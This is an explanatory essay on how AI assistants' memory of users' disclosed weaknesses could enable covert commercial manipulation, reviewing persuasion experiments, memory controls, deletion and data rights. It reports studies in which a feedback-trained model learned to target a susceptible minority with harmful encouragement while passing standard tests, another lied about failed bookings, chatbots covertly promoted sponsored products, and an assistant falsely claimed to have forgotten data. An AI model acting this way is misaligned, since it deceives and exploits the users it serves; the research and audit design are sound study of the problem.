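*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion gives her reasons she can weigh, and coercion takes away her other options, but in both cases she usually knows what is happening. Deception is one kind of manipulation on this account, though a manipulator can also exploit desires, emotions or mental shortcuts without lying.

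Suppose Ruth asked the assistant in March to stop her whenever she went shopping late at night. In November, when she is about to buy a coat at midnight, it reminds her of this request and suggests waiting until morning. That isn't manipulation, even though the reminder concerns a weakness and she has forgotten asking for it. She knows what the assistant is doing and why, and she can decide to make an exception for the coat.

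Now suppose she never made that request, but the assistant draws on her remark about anxiety and puts three cheaper coats at the top of its answer without explanation. The influence is hidden, but it is meant to protect her from her weakness. Susser and colleagues judge such nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or try to correct it. They don't object to nutrition labels, but they find it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because this relies on a bias that diners don't notice. The reordered list resembles the cafeteria. The assistant could avoid the problem by telling Ruth that it put cheaper coats first because of what she said in March.

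The clearest case is a sale timed to Ruth's anxiety. The software waits until 11:30 at night, when she seems, from its records, to spend more freely, and then shows her an offer on the coat that ends at midnight. She can see the price and the deadline, but not the reason for the timing. Susser and colleagues condemn a very similar practice, showing a psychiatrist's ads to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst. Even if Ruth's discount is genuine and every word of the offer is true, the offer works by reaching her when her judgement is weakest.

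Susser and colleagues think that manipulation always does some harm, even when it leaves people better off, because it interferes with how they decide and makes it hard for them to understand their own choices. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, objects that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology harms people's autonomy. One list of cheaper coats probably does little to Ruth's ability to run her own life. Years of such lists might weaken it more, but that is a guess.

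Requiring intent is awkward when software does the influencing. If an automated system learns from sales data that midnight offers work on Ruth, perhaps nobody decided to exploit her anxiety. Dorri and Zwick use a broader test, under which a company's use of past episodes is manipulative when it exploits vulnerabilities or systematically steers people towards the company's goals and against their own welfare. It makes little difference to Ruth whether a marketing manager or a training process found her weakness, so it makes sense to count both as manipulation and to consider intent when deciding who is to blame.

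### What forgetting adds

If Ruth remembered her March remark, she might guess why the offer came at 11:30. Because she has forgotten it, she could think back over the evening carefully and find only a nice coat at a good price. The same offer can therefore be covert for Ruth but fairly transparent to a user with a better memory.

Forgetting also makes it harder for her to do anything about the influence. Even if she suspects someone is steering her, she may blame the shop's website and clear her cookies, while the entry stays in the assistant's memory.

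A seller could also remember *how* it persuaded her. *MERIT* (2026) describes a research system for persuading the same user in conversations that recur over several years. It keeps separate memories of what each persona discussed, how trusting and receptive they are, which strategies have worked on them and how they negotiate. A shop using such a system might record that last winter Ruth resisted a discount but gave in when she heard that only two coats were left. Ruth would probably remember buying the coat, but she may never have known which sentence persuaded her. If so, the system would have an advantage over her even if she remembered her own thoughts perfectly.

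### What has to go wrong

A company can manipulate Ruth in this way only if its system has stored the weakness and the system's training, its instructions or the company's business rewards using it. The system also needs an opportunity to act when the weakness matters, and Ruth has to miss what is happening.

Assistants do store weaknesses, as the missed mortgage payments in Garimella's collection of ChatGPT memories show. A seller needs only one such entry.

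Assistants also have many opportunities to influence what people buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30–45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. There is less evidence about timing an offer to a vulnerable moment. Susser and colleagues recount a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal documents, Facebook could detect when teenagers felt stressed, defeated or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target ads. Even if a company can detect such moments, offers may not work better then. Testing this would require timing offers to moments when people are known to be feeling bad, which the main experiments on AI persuasion have not done.

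### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

A record of someone's weakness is useful to a seller only if knowing about a person makes them easier to influence. Two large experiments seem to give conflicting results on this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 had instructions to use these facts to argue more persuasively.

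People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal information about them had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without such information. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents got no detectable benefit from the information.

The paper originally concluded that personal information also made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported an error in that calculation. The information raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (P = 0.07). The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information can out-argue people, but it doesn't establish how much the information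 helped.

The other experiment was much larger. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported on 76,977 people in the UK who discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations labelled with this information, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The last two methods also used nine facts about the person's demographics and politics.

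Without personalisation, a conversation moved people's opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points, about 5% of the original effect, and no method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the studies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

After the correction, these results are fairly easy to reconcile. The debate experiment had only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, so its result is consistent with a large benefit or almost none. The larger experiment found a small benefit and measured it much more precisely. The experiments also used different tasks and scales, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

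The kind of information may matter too. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports studies of 1,788 people in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the matching also affected how much people were willing to pay or donate. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports no advantage when GPT-4 tailored political messages to people's personal attributes, even when it used more of them.

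Teeny and Matz argued that this null result did not rule out personalised persuasion by AI. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said the result might be a lower bound on what such targeting can do. Part of the argument is that tailoring a message to a trait should help only if the trait matters to the person. For example, Ruth may not care that an advertiser knows her age, but her anxiety affects how she shops.

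A more recent experiment found that personalisation can backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an invented city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant running GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. For some people, it explained these arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and told them so.

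Adding either the analogies or a warm tone alone made a neutral assistant less persuasive. Adding both left it about as persuasive as before. With every version, most people who had at first approved the budget later rejected it. Announcing the personalisation may have put some people off. If so, a seller would do better not to mention it, but the experiment can't confirm this because no version personalised the explanation without announcing it.

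Studies without a proper comparison group can overstate the benefit of personalisation. Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy when the researchers analysed the conversations afterwards. A fourth experiment included a group that did not get personalised answers, and the groups did not differ significantly.

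An AI without a profile can also learn a lot about someone during a conversation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI discussed investments with 240 people. Even the version without a personality or value profile received each person's initial rankings and reasons. Comparisons like this measure what a profile adds to what someone has just said. A remembered weakness might add more, because people rarely mention their weaknesses while shopping.

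None of these experiments gave the AI months of a person's real conversations. The personal information generally came from questions people had answered for the study, so they would usually have remembered giving it. It was also mostly ordinary background or political information, not confessions about money or anxiety. The results therefore cast doubt on the idea that any personal detail makes AI much more persuasive, but they don't show how persuasive an AI would be if it used a weakness the person had forgotten disclosing.

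A small average effect can also conceal a large effect on a few people. If personal information moved 2% of people by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by

$$0.02 \times 20 = 0.4 \text{ points}$$

This is close to the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found, but so is a shift of 0.4 points in everybody. We can't tell from the average which of these happened, and a company looking for people to exploit would be interested in the 2%.

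### Persuasion that shoppers don't notice

A shopping assistant can steer people without remembering anything about them. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments on commercial persuasion, 2,012 regular ebook readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly designated one book in five as sponsored. Some people used a search engine, and others used a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score is the average share of the books people named as promoted that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

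| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same instructions, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

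Replacing the search engine with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change how often readers chose sponsored books. Telling the chatbot to promote those books led to a large increase. It often did this by giving the other books dull descriptions or adding warnings about them. It also related sponsored books to the reader's own tastes much more often than it did with other books. Conversations with more of this personalisation were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the link was stronger for warnings about the alternatives. These are correlations, because the models selected which techniques to use.

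The stakes were low, since people were choosing a free book, and only about a third preferred the book they chose to a dollar in cash. Ruth would presumably think harder about a $900 coat. But the experiment lasted only one session and promoted books at random. A real seller could choose products that suited the customer and build trust over months.

These shoppers had nothing to forget, yet only 22% of those who used the openly promotional chatbot reported noticing any bias, so forgetting is not the main reason people miss this kind of steering. Forgetting would matter more once someone has noticed that the assistant is pushing a coat and tries to understand why it chose that moment or that argument.

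The labels reduced the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people saw that a book was sponsored without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. A "Sponsored" label on Ruth's coat would have the same limitation, and she wouldn't learn from it that the offer was connected to her anxiety.

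Sales figures alone would not reveal manipulation either, because Ruth might resist a manipulative offer or buy the coat after honest advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, therefore separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India.

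### Training that rewards finding a weakness

A model can learn to exploit people without its developer telling it to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small, older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use with a therapy chatbot. Most approved of responsible advice, but a susceptible group approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

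Even when the susceptible group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave almost everyone else appropriate advice. The results held even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

The researchers also tried to prevent this by adding safety examples to the training data, but this did not help much, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in a travel-booking task, a model that had learned to lie about failed bookings discouraged people from making the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the model that targeted 2% of therapy users, because it behaved normally unless it was talking to a susceptible user.

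The researchers deliberately created conditions that favoured manipulation. They decided that some users would reward harmful advice, and the relevant clues were already in the prompt, so the model didn't have to retrieve them from months of chats. The experiment shows that an ordinary training method can produce a model that finds and exploits a susceptible minority, but not that commercial training has done so. In practice, a user profile could supply the clues. Williams and colleagues mention ChatGPT's memory as a way harmful behaviour could become specific to one person.

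Companies do train models on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its assistant to earn more of the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on messages. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who left more hearts were more likely to keep using the assistant. The training also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

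In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly optimised model received 28% more hearts than the original, a rise from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also scored lower for helpfulness and started saying goodbye for no good reason, apparently because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat.

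The model learned the unnecessary goodbyes without anyone at Meta asking for them, though they were not manipulation. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, not by how vulnerable the users were, so the results do not show whether the training affected some people worse than others. Their reward model also received at most ten turns of earlier conversation, not a long-term profile.

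A system rewarded for sales and given access to Ruth's profile would have a reason to look for her weakness and a way to find it. Dorri and Zwick expect something similar from companies that run many small tests on their customers. They predict that companies with more memory will learn faster which tactics work, and may keep using those tactics even when they are ethically doubtful.

### Advertising based on what people tell an assistant

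Advertising gives a company a direct financial reason to use people's conversations. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and ads they saw in its apps. Someone who had talked about hiking, for example, might see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, sexual orientation and political views for advertising.

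When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it said that past chats could help determine which ads people saw. It also said that it would label the ads and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers would not influence those answers or have access to people's chats or memories. Users could turn off ad personalisation.

Keeping ads separate from answers is important. In the book experiment, showing sponsored products first barely changed people's choices, while having the chatbot argue for them had a large effect. If ads stay outside the conversation, Ruth's assistant will not use its knowledge of her to talk her into the coat. But the company could still use that knowledge to choose which ad she sees or when.

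Rules about sensitive topics only partly protect users. A system might class "I overspend when I'm anxious" as a remark about health and exclude it from advertising, but treat "I'm looking for a winter coat" as an ordinary shopping interest. It could also learn from Ruth's clicks that she responds to ads at 11:30 at night. An advertising system could then show her ads when she is most vulnerable, without using what she said in March.

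Even if advertisers can't see a user's chats, the provider can still use what she confided there for an advertiser's benefit. A company without ads can have similar incentives if it earns commission on sales or wants to stop people cancelling their subscriptions. Outsiders can also tamper with an assistant's stored memories, so the company that keeps those memories isn't the only one that could exploit them.

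### Whether this has happened

No deployed assistant has been publicly shown to exploit a weakness it remembered about a user. There is evidence for separate parts of the process, but from different systems. ChatGPT has stored intimate details about real people, chatbots in an experiment steered shoppers, and a small model in a simulation learned to target susceptible users.

An outside researcher could look for the complete process by setting up many test accounts. Half would have an entry saying that the user overspends late at night when anxious, and half would have a neutral entry of similar length. The accounts would ask the same question about a coat at noon and at 11:30 at night. If *p* is the share of answers that press the user to buy, the important figure is

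$$\Delta = (p_{\text{anxious, night}} - p_{\text{anxious, noon}}) - (p_{\text{neutral, night}} - p_{\text{neutral, noon}})$$

Suppose the assistant pressed the anxious accounts to buy in 30% of answers at night and 10% at noon, and pressed the neutral accounts in 12% at night and 10% at noon. Then Δ would be 18 percentage points, and this extra pressure would appear only when the assistant had a record of the anxiety and it was night, when the anxiety could be exploited. A negative Δ could mean that the assistant was protecting anxious users by pressing them less at night. Researchers would need to measure the timing and content of ads separately, since a company could exploit the remembered entry in its ads while keeping the answers neutral.

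Even a careful test could miss a system that targeted only a few people or relied on months of real behaviour, which new accounts lack. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing a system is difficult without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. The company has all three, but Ruth has only the conversation on her screen and what she remembers of earlier ones.

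## What users can see, correct and delete

Ruth can use her assistant's memory settings as well as the conversation on her screen. Some of these controls take effect before she confides anything, and others when the software saves information, when the assistant answers, or only afterwards. The timing affects how much she has to remember for a control to help her.

| When the control acts | Examples | What Ruth has to know |
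|---|---|---|
| Before she discloses something | Temporary chat; rewording a question | That she is about to say something she won't want kept |
| When the software saves it | Claude's rule on sensitive topics; the FENCE prototype | Which kinds of information she wants left out |
| When the assistant answers | ChatGPT's list of sources; asking again without memory | That her history might affect the answer |
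| Afterwards | Memory summary; editing; deletion | What the assistant has stored, and where |

### Chats that add nothing to memory

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all let users start a chat that won't add to memory. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before it begins. Users can't change this choice later. So if Ruth opened a temporary chat in November for a fresh opinion on the coat without selecting that option, her March remark could still affect the answer. If she then saved the chat, it would become a regular one that ChatGPT could remember.

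Claude has a simpler arrangement. The user can turn off "Memory" in a menu when opening a new chat, and Claude then neither uses its memory nor adds to it. The user can't change this setting once a task starts. Android Authority reports that Gemini's temporary chats stay out of the user's history and that Google doesn't use them for personalisation or training. Google keeps them for up to 72 hours, according to Gadget Review's *Google Gemini Gets Smarter (And More Private) With New Chat Features*.

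All these options require Ruth to decide before she types anything. In March she opened a chat about a household budget, but her anxiety also came up. Some users surveyed for *What should AI forget?* had also revealed more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. By the time they realised, it was too late to make the chat temporary.

Claude now saves information during the conversation, so users also have less time to reconsider what it keeps. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes the pause at the end of a chat, when a user might have decided the chat wasn't worth keeping.

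Keeping subjects separate is less drastic than doing without memory. Anthropic gives each project in Claude its own memory, so if Ruth discussed money only in a budget project, the remark would stay out of her chats about gardening but would still be available in the budget project if she asked there about the coat.

### Rewording the question

Another approach is to change what the user types. Attribution Shield, a tool built by Dash and colleagues, suggests a less personal version of the user's message. For example, it rewrites "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

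The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. One version used models trained on data from five users, and the other used models given a few examples in the prompt. GPT-4o judged that 94.4% of the trained version's rewordings, and all of the other version's, revealed less about the user than the original questions did. Two of the researchers also checked, and put the figures at 100% for the trained version and 95.8% for the other. They judged that the answers remained useful in 87% and 91% of cases, respectively.

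These are good results for a small test, but the researchers compared the wording of the questions, not what ChatGPT saved afterward. A system that records "User likes Nirvana" after a request for similar bands might also record an interest in quitting cannabis. The researchers also chose questions that ChatGPT could answer without the earlier conversation, and these are probably the easiest to make impersonal. Ruth, for example, would have to describe her habits to get a budget that allowed for them.

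### Rules for what the software saves

With a rule that covers whole categories of information, users don't have to anticipate each disclosure. Anthropic applies such a rule to sensitive topics in Claude, but a provider and its users may disagree about what is sensitive.

For *What should AI forget?*, published in October 2026, researchers asked 146 people about times when they had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it. The participants described 179 incidents, which the researchers sorted into 15 categories:

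- Seven concern a person's circumstances and identity: identifying details, health, finances, legal matters, career-sensitive information, cultural and ethnic background, and religious, political or other beliefs.
- Three concern relationships: romantic partners, family, and tensions with other people.
- Five concern intimate or painful matters: sex and the body, emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, traumatic events, and stigmatised activities.

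Ruth's remark falls under both finances and emotional vulnerability. Anthropic's published rules name topics such as health, race, religion and politics, but the researchers found no explicit mention of emotional vulnerability or negative self-image, so Claude's rule might not cover the remark.

The survey can't show how common such regrets are, because the researchers recruited only people who had already wanted an AI to forget something. It also relied on participants remembering what they had disclosed, so Ruth could not have reported her March remark. The categories therefore cover only disclosures that people remember and are bothered by.

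The researchers then built a prototype called FENCE, which works as a gate between a conversation and the assistant's memory:

1. When users set it up, they choose which of the 15 categories to protect. All of them are on by default.
2. A small language model checks each message for those categories.
3. If it finds a match, the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours, or up to a week if the user prefers.
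4. A banner names the category that triggered the rule. The user can then choose to keep the conversation in the chat history but out of memory, or to treat it as an ordinary chat.

In a test with 1,300 messages, the model found 82% of the category matches that the researchers had identified, but about a third of the matches it reported were wrong. A larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94%, with about the same share of wrong matches. The researchers had written or selected about four in five of the test messages to fit a category. Sensitive messages are probably rarer in everyday use, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

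Fifteen people tried both FENCE and a version with only the usual after-the-fact memory controls. The order varied, and each person used both versions for a single invented situation based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget.

| Measure | Median with usual controls | Median with FENCE | People who scored FENCE higher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Understanding of what memory does | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 of 15 |
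| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 of 15 |
| Mental effort | 4 | 3 | 2 of 15 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the reduction in effort was not. FENCE also began by explaining how it treated protected and ordinary chats, which may account for part of the improvement in understanding. Each session lasted about an hour, too short for anyone to miss something the software hadn't saved.

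Some participants disagreed with the rule even when the model had applied it correctly. One pointed out that a novelist might want an assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. The same person thought it was "not ideal" to exclude a chat containing months of other material because of one sensitive passage.

The researchers defend strict protection partly by arguing that a user can add something useful that the gate kept out, whereas an unwanted memory is hard to undo. This argument is weaker when the user has forgotten what was kept out. If FENCE had blocked Ruth's remark, nobody could use it against her in November, but the assistant also couldn't remind her of it when she was about to buy the coat. She would be unlikely to add it herself, because she has forgotten making it. She could describe the habit again only if she still knew she had it.

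Software can also save private details in a form that limits how it uses them. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores exact details, such as an email address, apart from the memory it normally searches. The searchable memory contains a substitute or a vaguer description. If a task needs the exact detail, the system asks the user for permission to retrieve it.

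In tests with synthetic users, this system revealed exact private details in 0.33% of answers to questions that required only the user's preferences, compared with 16% when the model received the user's full history. When users had refused permission, the system still revealed such details in just over 1% of answers.

Asking permission just before using stored information helps someone with Ruth's memory, because she can learn from the request that the information exists. Hiding exact details protects her bank account number better than her March remark, because even a vague entry such as "User has difficulty with spending" could influence advice about a coat.

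### Seeing what influenced an answer

In ChatGPT, a list called Sources may appear below an answer that draws on personal information. It can include past chats, saved memories, files and emails. The user can open a source, correct or delete a saved memory, or mark a source as irrelevant. This list suits Ruth's situation better than ChatGPT's other controls because she could use it without remembering the March chat. If that chat appeared there when she asked about the coat, she could read her own words before deciding.

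But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. If the list included Ruth's clothing budget but not her anxiety, she might conclude that only the budget had mattered. The list also disappears when a user shares a conversation through a link. A friend Ruth asked for a second opinion would see the advice but not which memories had contributed to it.

Willison found that in 2025 Claude, unlike ChatGPT, searched past chats in steps the user could see. Claude has since gained memory files, so it may now recall things that those searches don't show.

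Another ChatGPT control, "Don't mention this again", could make it harder to notice when remembered information affects an answer. OpenAI says the control reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI doesn't promise that the information will stop affecting answers. Suppose Ruth grew tired of hearing about her late-night spending and selected this option. If ChatGPT stopped mentioning the habit but still took it into account, she would lose the reminders that it was doing so.

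She can check for such hidden influence herself by asking about the coat several times in regular chats and several times in unpersonalised temporary ones. If the assistant keeps steering her towards cheaper coats only in the regular chats, her history is probably the reason. She can do this without remembering anything she has disclosed. But the comparison won't show which entry made the difference, or whether the assistant was sensibly allowing for her budget. It would also be tedious to repeat for every question.

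Interviews with disabled users help explain why people might prefer controls at this stage. Many of them find memory useful because they otherwise have to explain their needs in every new chat. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used AI assistants or had cut back on using them. Seven welcomed the assistant remembering information about their disability or body.

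Assistants could also bring up that information when it was no use. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. Whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that a caregiver should loosen the bottle cap, even if no caregiver was there. The participant had given up correcting it. Another participant did research for clients, and an assistant recorded that the participant worked for organisations they had only asked about.

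The interviewer suggested a switch on each message to control whether the assistant remembered it. Of the eight people who discussed this, four didn't want it. One said they couldn't tell in advance when a fact would be relevant. Another wouldn't use the switch because they didn't notice when the assistant saved things. Five people discussed a visible record of what was stored, or of where the information in an answer came from, and all five liked the idea. One wanted the assistant to say what it was recalling and why it had brought it up.

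The interviews were few and the people in them were reacting to ideas, so their answers don't show what people would do with working controls. But the objection to the switch also applies to Ruth, who could not have known in March that her remark would matter to a November question about a coat.

### Deleting one fact from ChatGPT

Suppose Ruth does remember her remark and wants ChatGPT to forget that she overspends when she is anxious. OpenAI says the steps depend on where the information is stored, so she may have to look in several places.

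1. **Chats.** She deletes the March chat and any others that mention the habit, including archived ones. This doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that ChatGPT made from them.
2. **Saved memories.** Deleting the entry stops ChatGPT from using it to personalise answers, but doesn't remove the information from any chats she has kept.
3. **The memory summary.** She removes the habit from the summary if it appears there.
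4. **Files and connected apps.** She deletes a budget spreadsheet with a note about anxious spending, and disconnects Gmail if an email to her sister mentions it. Disconnecting prevents future access, but past chats that used the email remain.
5. **Logs.** She has no control over this last step. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, and other deletions can take time to go through.

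She mentioned the habit again in a June chat, and if she misses that chat, ChatGPT may still be able to use it. Such a chat is hard to find even for someone who knows what she is looking for.

Switching memory off is easier, but it leaves past chats in place, according to OpenAI's help page. If Ruth turned memory off in April and on again in November, ChatGPT could create new memories from the March chat. A separate option, "Delete and turn off memory", also deletes the remembered information shown in the summary, but it too leaves the chats.

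Some ChatGPT accounts have separate settings for saved memories and past chats. If a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT has learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but doesn't delete the chats or the saved memories. OpenAI explained in an older help page that turning off saved memories doesn't delete them either. Whatever settings the user chooses, OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

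The table compares ChatGPT's controls with those of Gemini and Claude.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview of memory | Prose summary that may leave things out | Summary in categories, with a history of changes | List of files by topic |
| Correcting a fact | Highlight it or type a correction | Edit the text or type a request | Edit the file |
| Clearing memory | Delete from each place separately | Turn off Memory, delete chats and turn off Keep Activity | Reset memory |

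Google's controls are newer, and it is unclear who can use them. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the summary is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, although it also worked on a free account elsewhere. It requires Keep Activity to be on, so anyone who turns that setting off may lose the page that shows what Gemini remembers.

Ellis tested deletion by telling Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats. Gemini could then no longer give the number of cats, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats in her memory summary. If the deleted fact were a diagnosis or an affair, even a record of the subject could be revealing.

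In Gemini, as in ChatGPT, one fact can have several sources. *What should AI forget?* notes that Google tells users they may need to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that supplied the information. Deleting a Gemini chat also removes it from the separate activity record, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*.

### Finding what one has forgotten

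Deletion is a poor remedy for forgotten disclosures because Ruth would have to find something she doesn't know is there. The obvious reply is that she doesn't have to remember it, because she can read a summary of the assistant's memory and delete whatever she doesn't like.

A summary might help Ruth recognise a remark that she could never have listed herself. One of Taheri and colleagues' interviewees regularly asks two assistants what they know, finds the answers about 90% right and corrects the rest. A summary could also give Ruth the directory she lacks, at least until she forgets its contents.

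But she can recognise only what the summary includes. OpenAI calls ChatGPT's summary a high-level view and says that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that it doesn't display individually. "Unsuitable" could include the sensitive or unflattering entries that a user would most want to find. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the older list of saved memories, which makes individual entries easier to check, but the chats they came from remain.

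A provider may also have a reason to hide unflattering entries from users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* reports what former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said about the introduction of ChatGPT's memory. He said the original plan was to let users see and edit their profiles, but people reacted so badly to descriptions like "has narcissistic tendencies" that the company hid them. His own profile upset him too. He also blamed these reactions for the decision to train the model to be more flattering, and said that turning memory off doesn't undo that training.

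This is one person's recollection, and it isn't entirely clear which product he meant. The Decoder applies it to ChatGPT, but Parakhin had worked at Microsoft and described arguing with his own team. Providers now show users at least some of what they store. Still, his account suggests how a company could hide a profile just to avoid offending users. They then couldn't correct it, though the assistant could go on using it.

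A complete summary would still help only people who open it. There seems to be no public figure for how many users look at their memory settings, so the best evidence comes from small studies. In the FENCE experiment, participants were told to assume that they didn't want the assistant to keep certain information, and then used the version with ordinary controls. Only three of the 15 found the page for managing memory. Seven asked the assistant to forget, delete or stop keeping the information, and two deleted the conversation.

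ChatGPT can delete a saved memory on request, but the chat remains, and the assistant's claim to have forgotten something is weak evidence that anything has changed. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number and then tested it. The assistant said it no longer remembered, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it." The researchers argue that confirmation should come from a record made by the memory software, because a model can give a plausible but false account of its own behaviour.

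Of the 12 people in the disability interviews, one had never checked what the assistant remembered, and another learned only during the interview that assistants had memory. A third, who was technically skilled, described the settings as "quite buried". Several participants worked in technology, so the general public may be even less familiar with these settings.

A rough calculation shows why opening the summary matters so much. To find a forgotten disclosure, Ruth has to open the summary, the summary has to include the disclosure, and she has to recognise it as something she wants to remove. Suppose the chances of these are 20%, 80% and 90%. The 20% matches the three in 15 who found the page in the experiment, and the other figures are invented. Her chance of finding the disclosure is then

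$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 14.4\%$$

Making the summary complete would raise Ruth's chance only to 18%, while getting every user to read the existing summary would raise it to 72%. The experiment used an unfamiliar prototype, so people might find the page more easily in an app they use every day, but the participants, unlike Ruth, had a reason to look for it. Still, unless most users already read their summaries, getting more of them to do so would help more than making the summaries complete.

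A provider could do this by showing users a few old entries every month or two and asking whether to keep them. Ruth might see "You mentioned overspending late at night when anxious (March)" in June, while she could still remember the conversation. Some people would find these prompts annoying or upsetting, and many would probably dismiss them without reading them.

Automatic expiry doesn't require users to read anything. Google (2026) already lets Gemini users change how long it keeps their activity before deleting it automatically. One of the disabled participants wanted a similar setting for memory, with a one-year limit and the option to have an assistant forget a project once it was finished. With a six-month limit on both chats and memories, Ruth's remark would have disappeared in September, before she asked about the coat. But if she had asked the assistant in March to stop her from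 shopping late at night, that request would have disappeared too.

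## Legal rights, portability and duties of loyalty

Ruth's provider decides which memory controls to offer and can change them, but some legal rights apply regardless of those controls. Rules that let her see the record or make the company erase it narrow the gap between what she and the company retain. Most other rules don't change that gap. Correction makes the record more accurate, portability makes it easier for her to leave the provider, and bans on manipulation and duties of loyalty restrict how the company may use what it knows.

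### Seeing, correcting and erasing the record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, the organisation must provide the actual data, not just a summary. The EDPB's *Right of access* (2025) adds that the first copy is free, the organisation normally has a month to reply, and people don't have to justify their requests.

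This right suits someone who has forgotten what she disclosed, because she can ask for all her data. If Ruth lived in the EU, the reply should include her March remark. The ChatGPT users who donated their memory entries to researchers obtained their data under the same law. But Ruth would have to read through months of chats to find one sentence, and she would start to forget what she had read. If she asked too often, the company could charge a fee or refuse.

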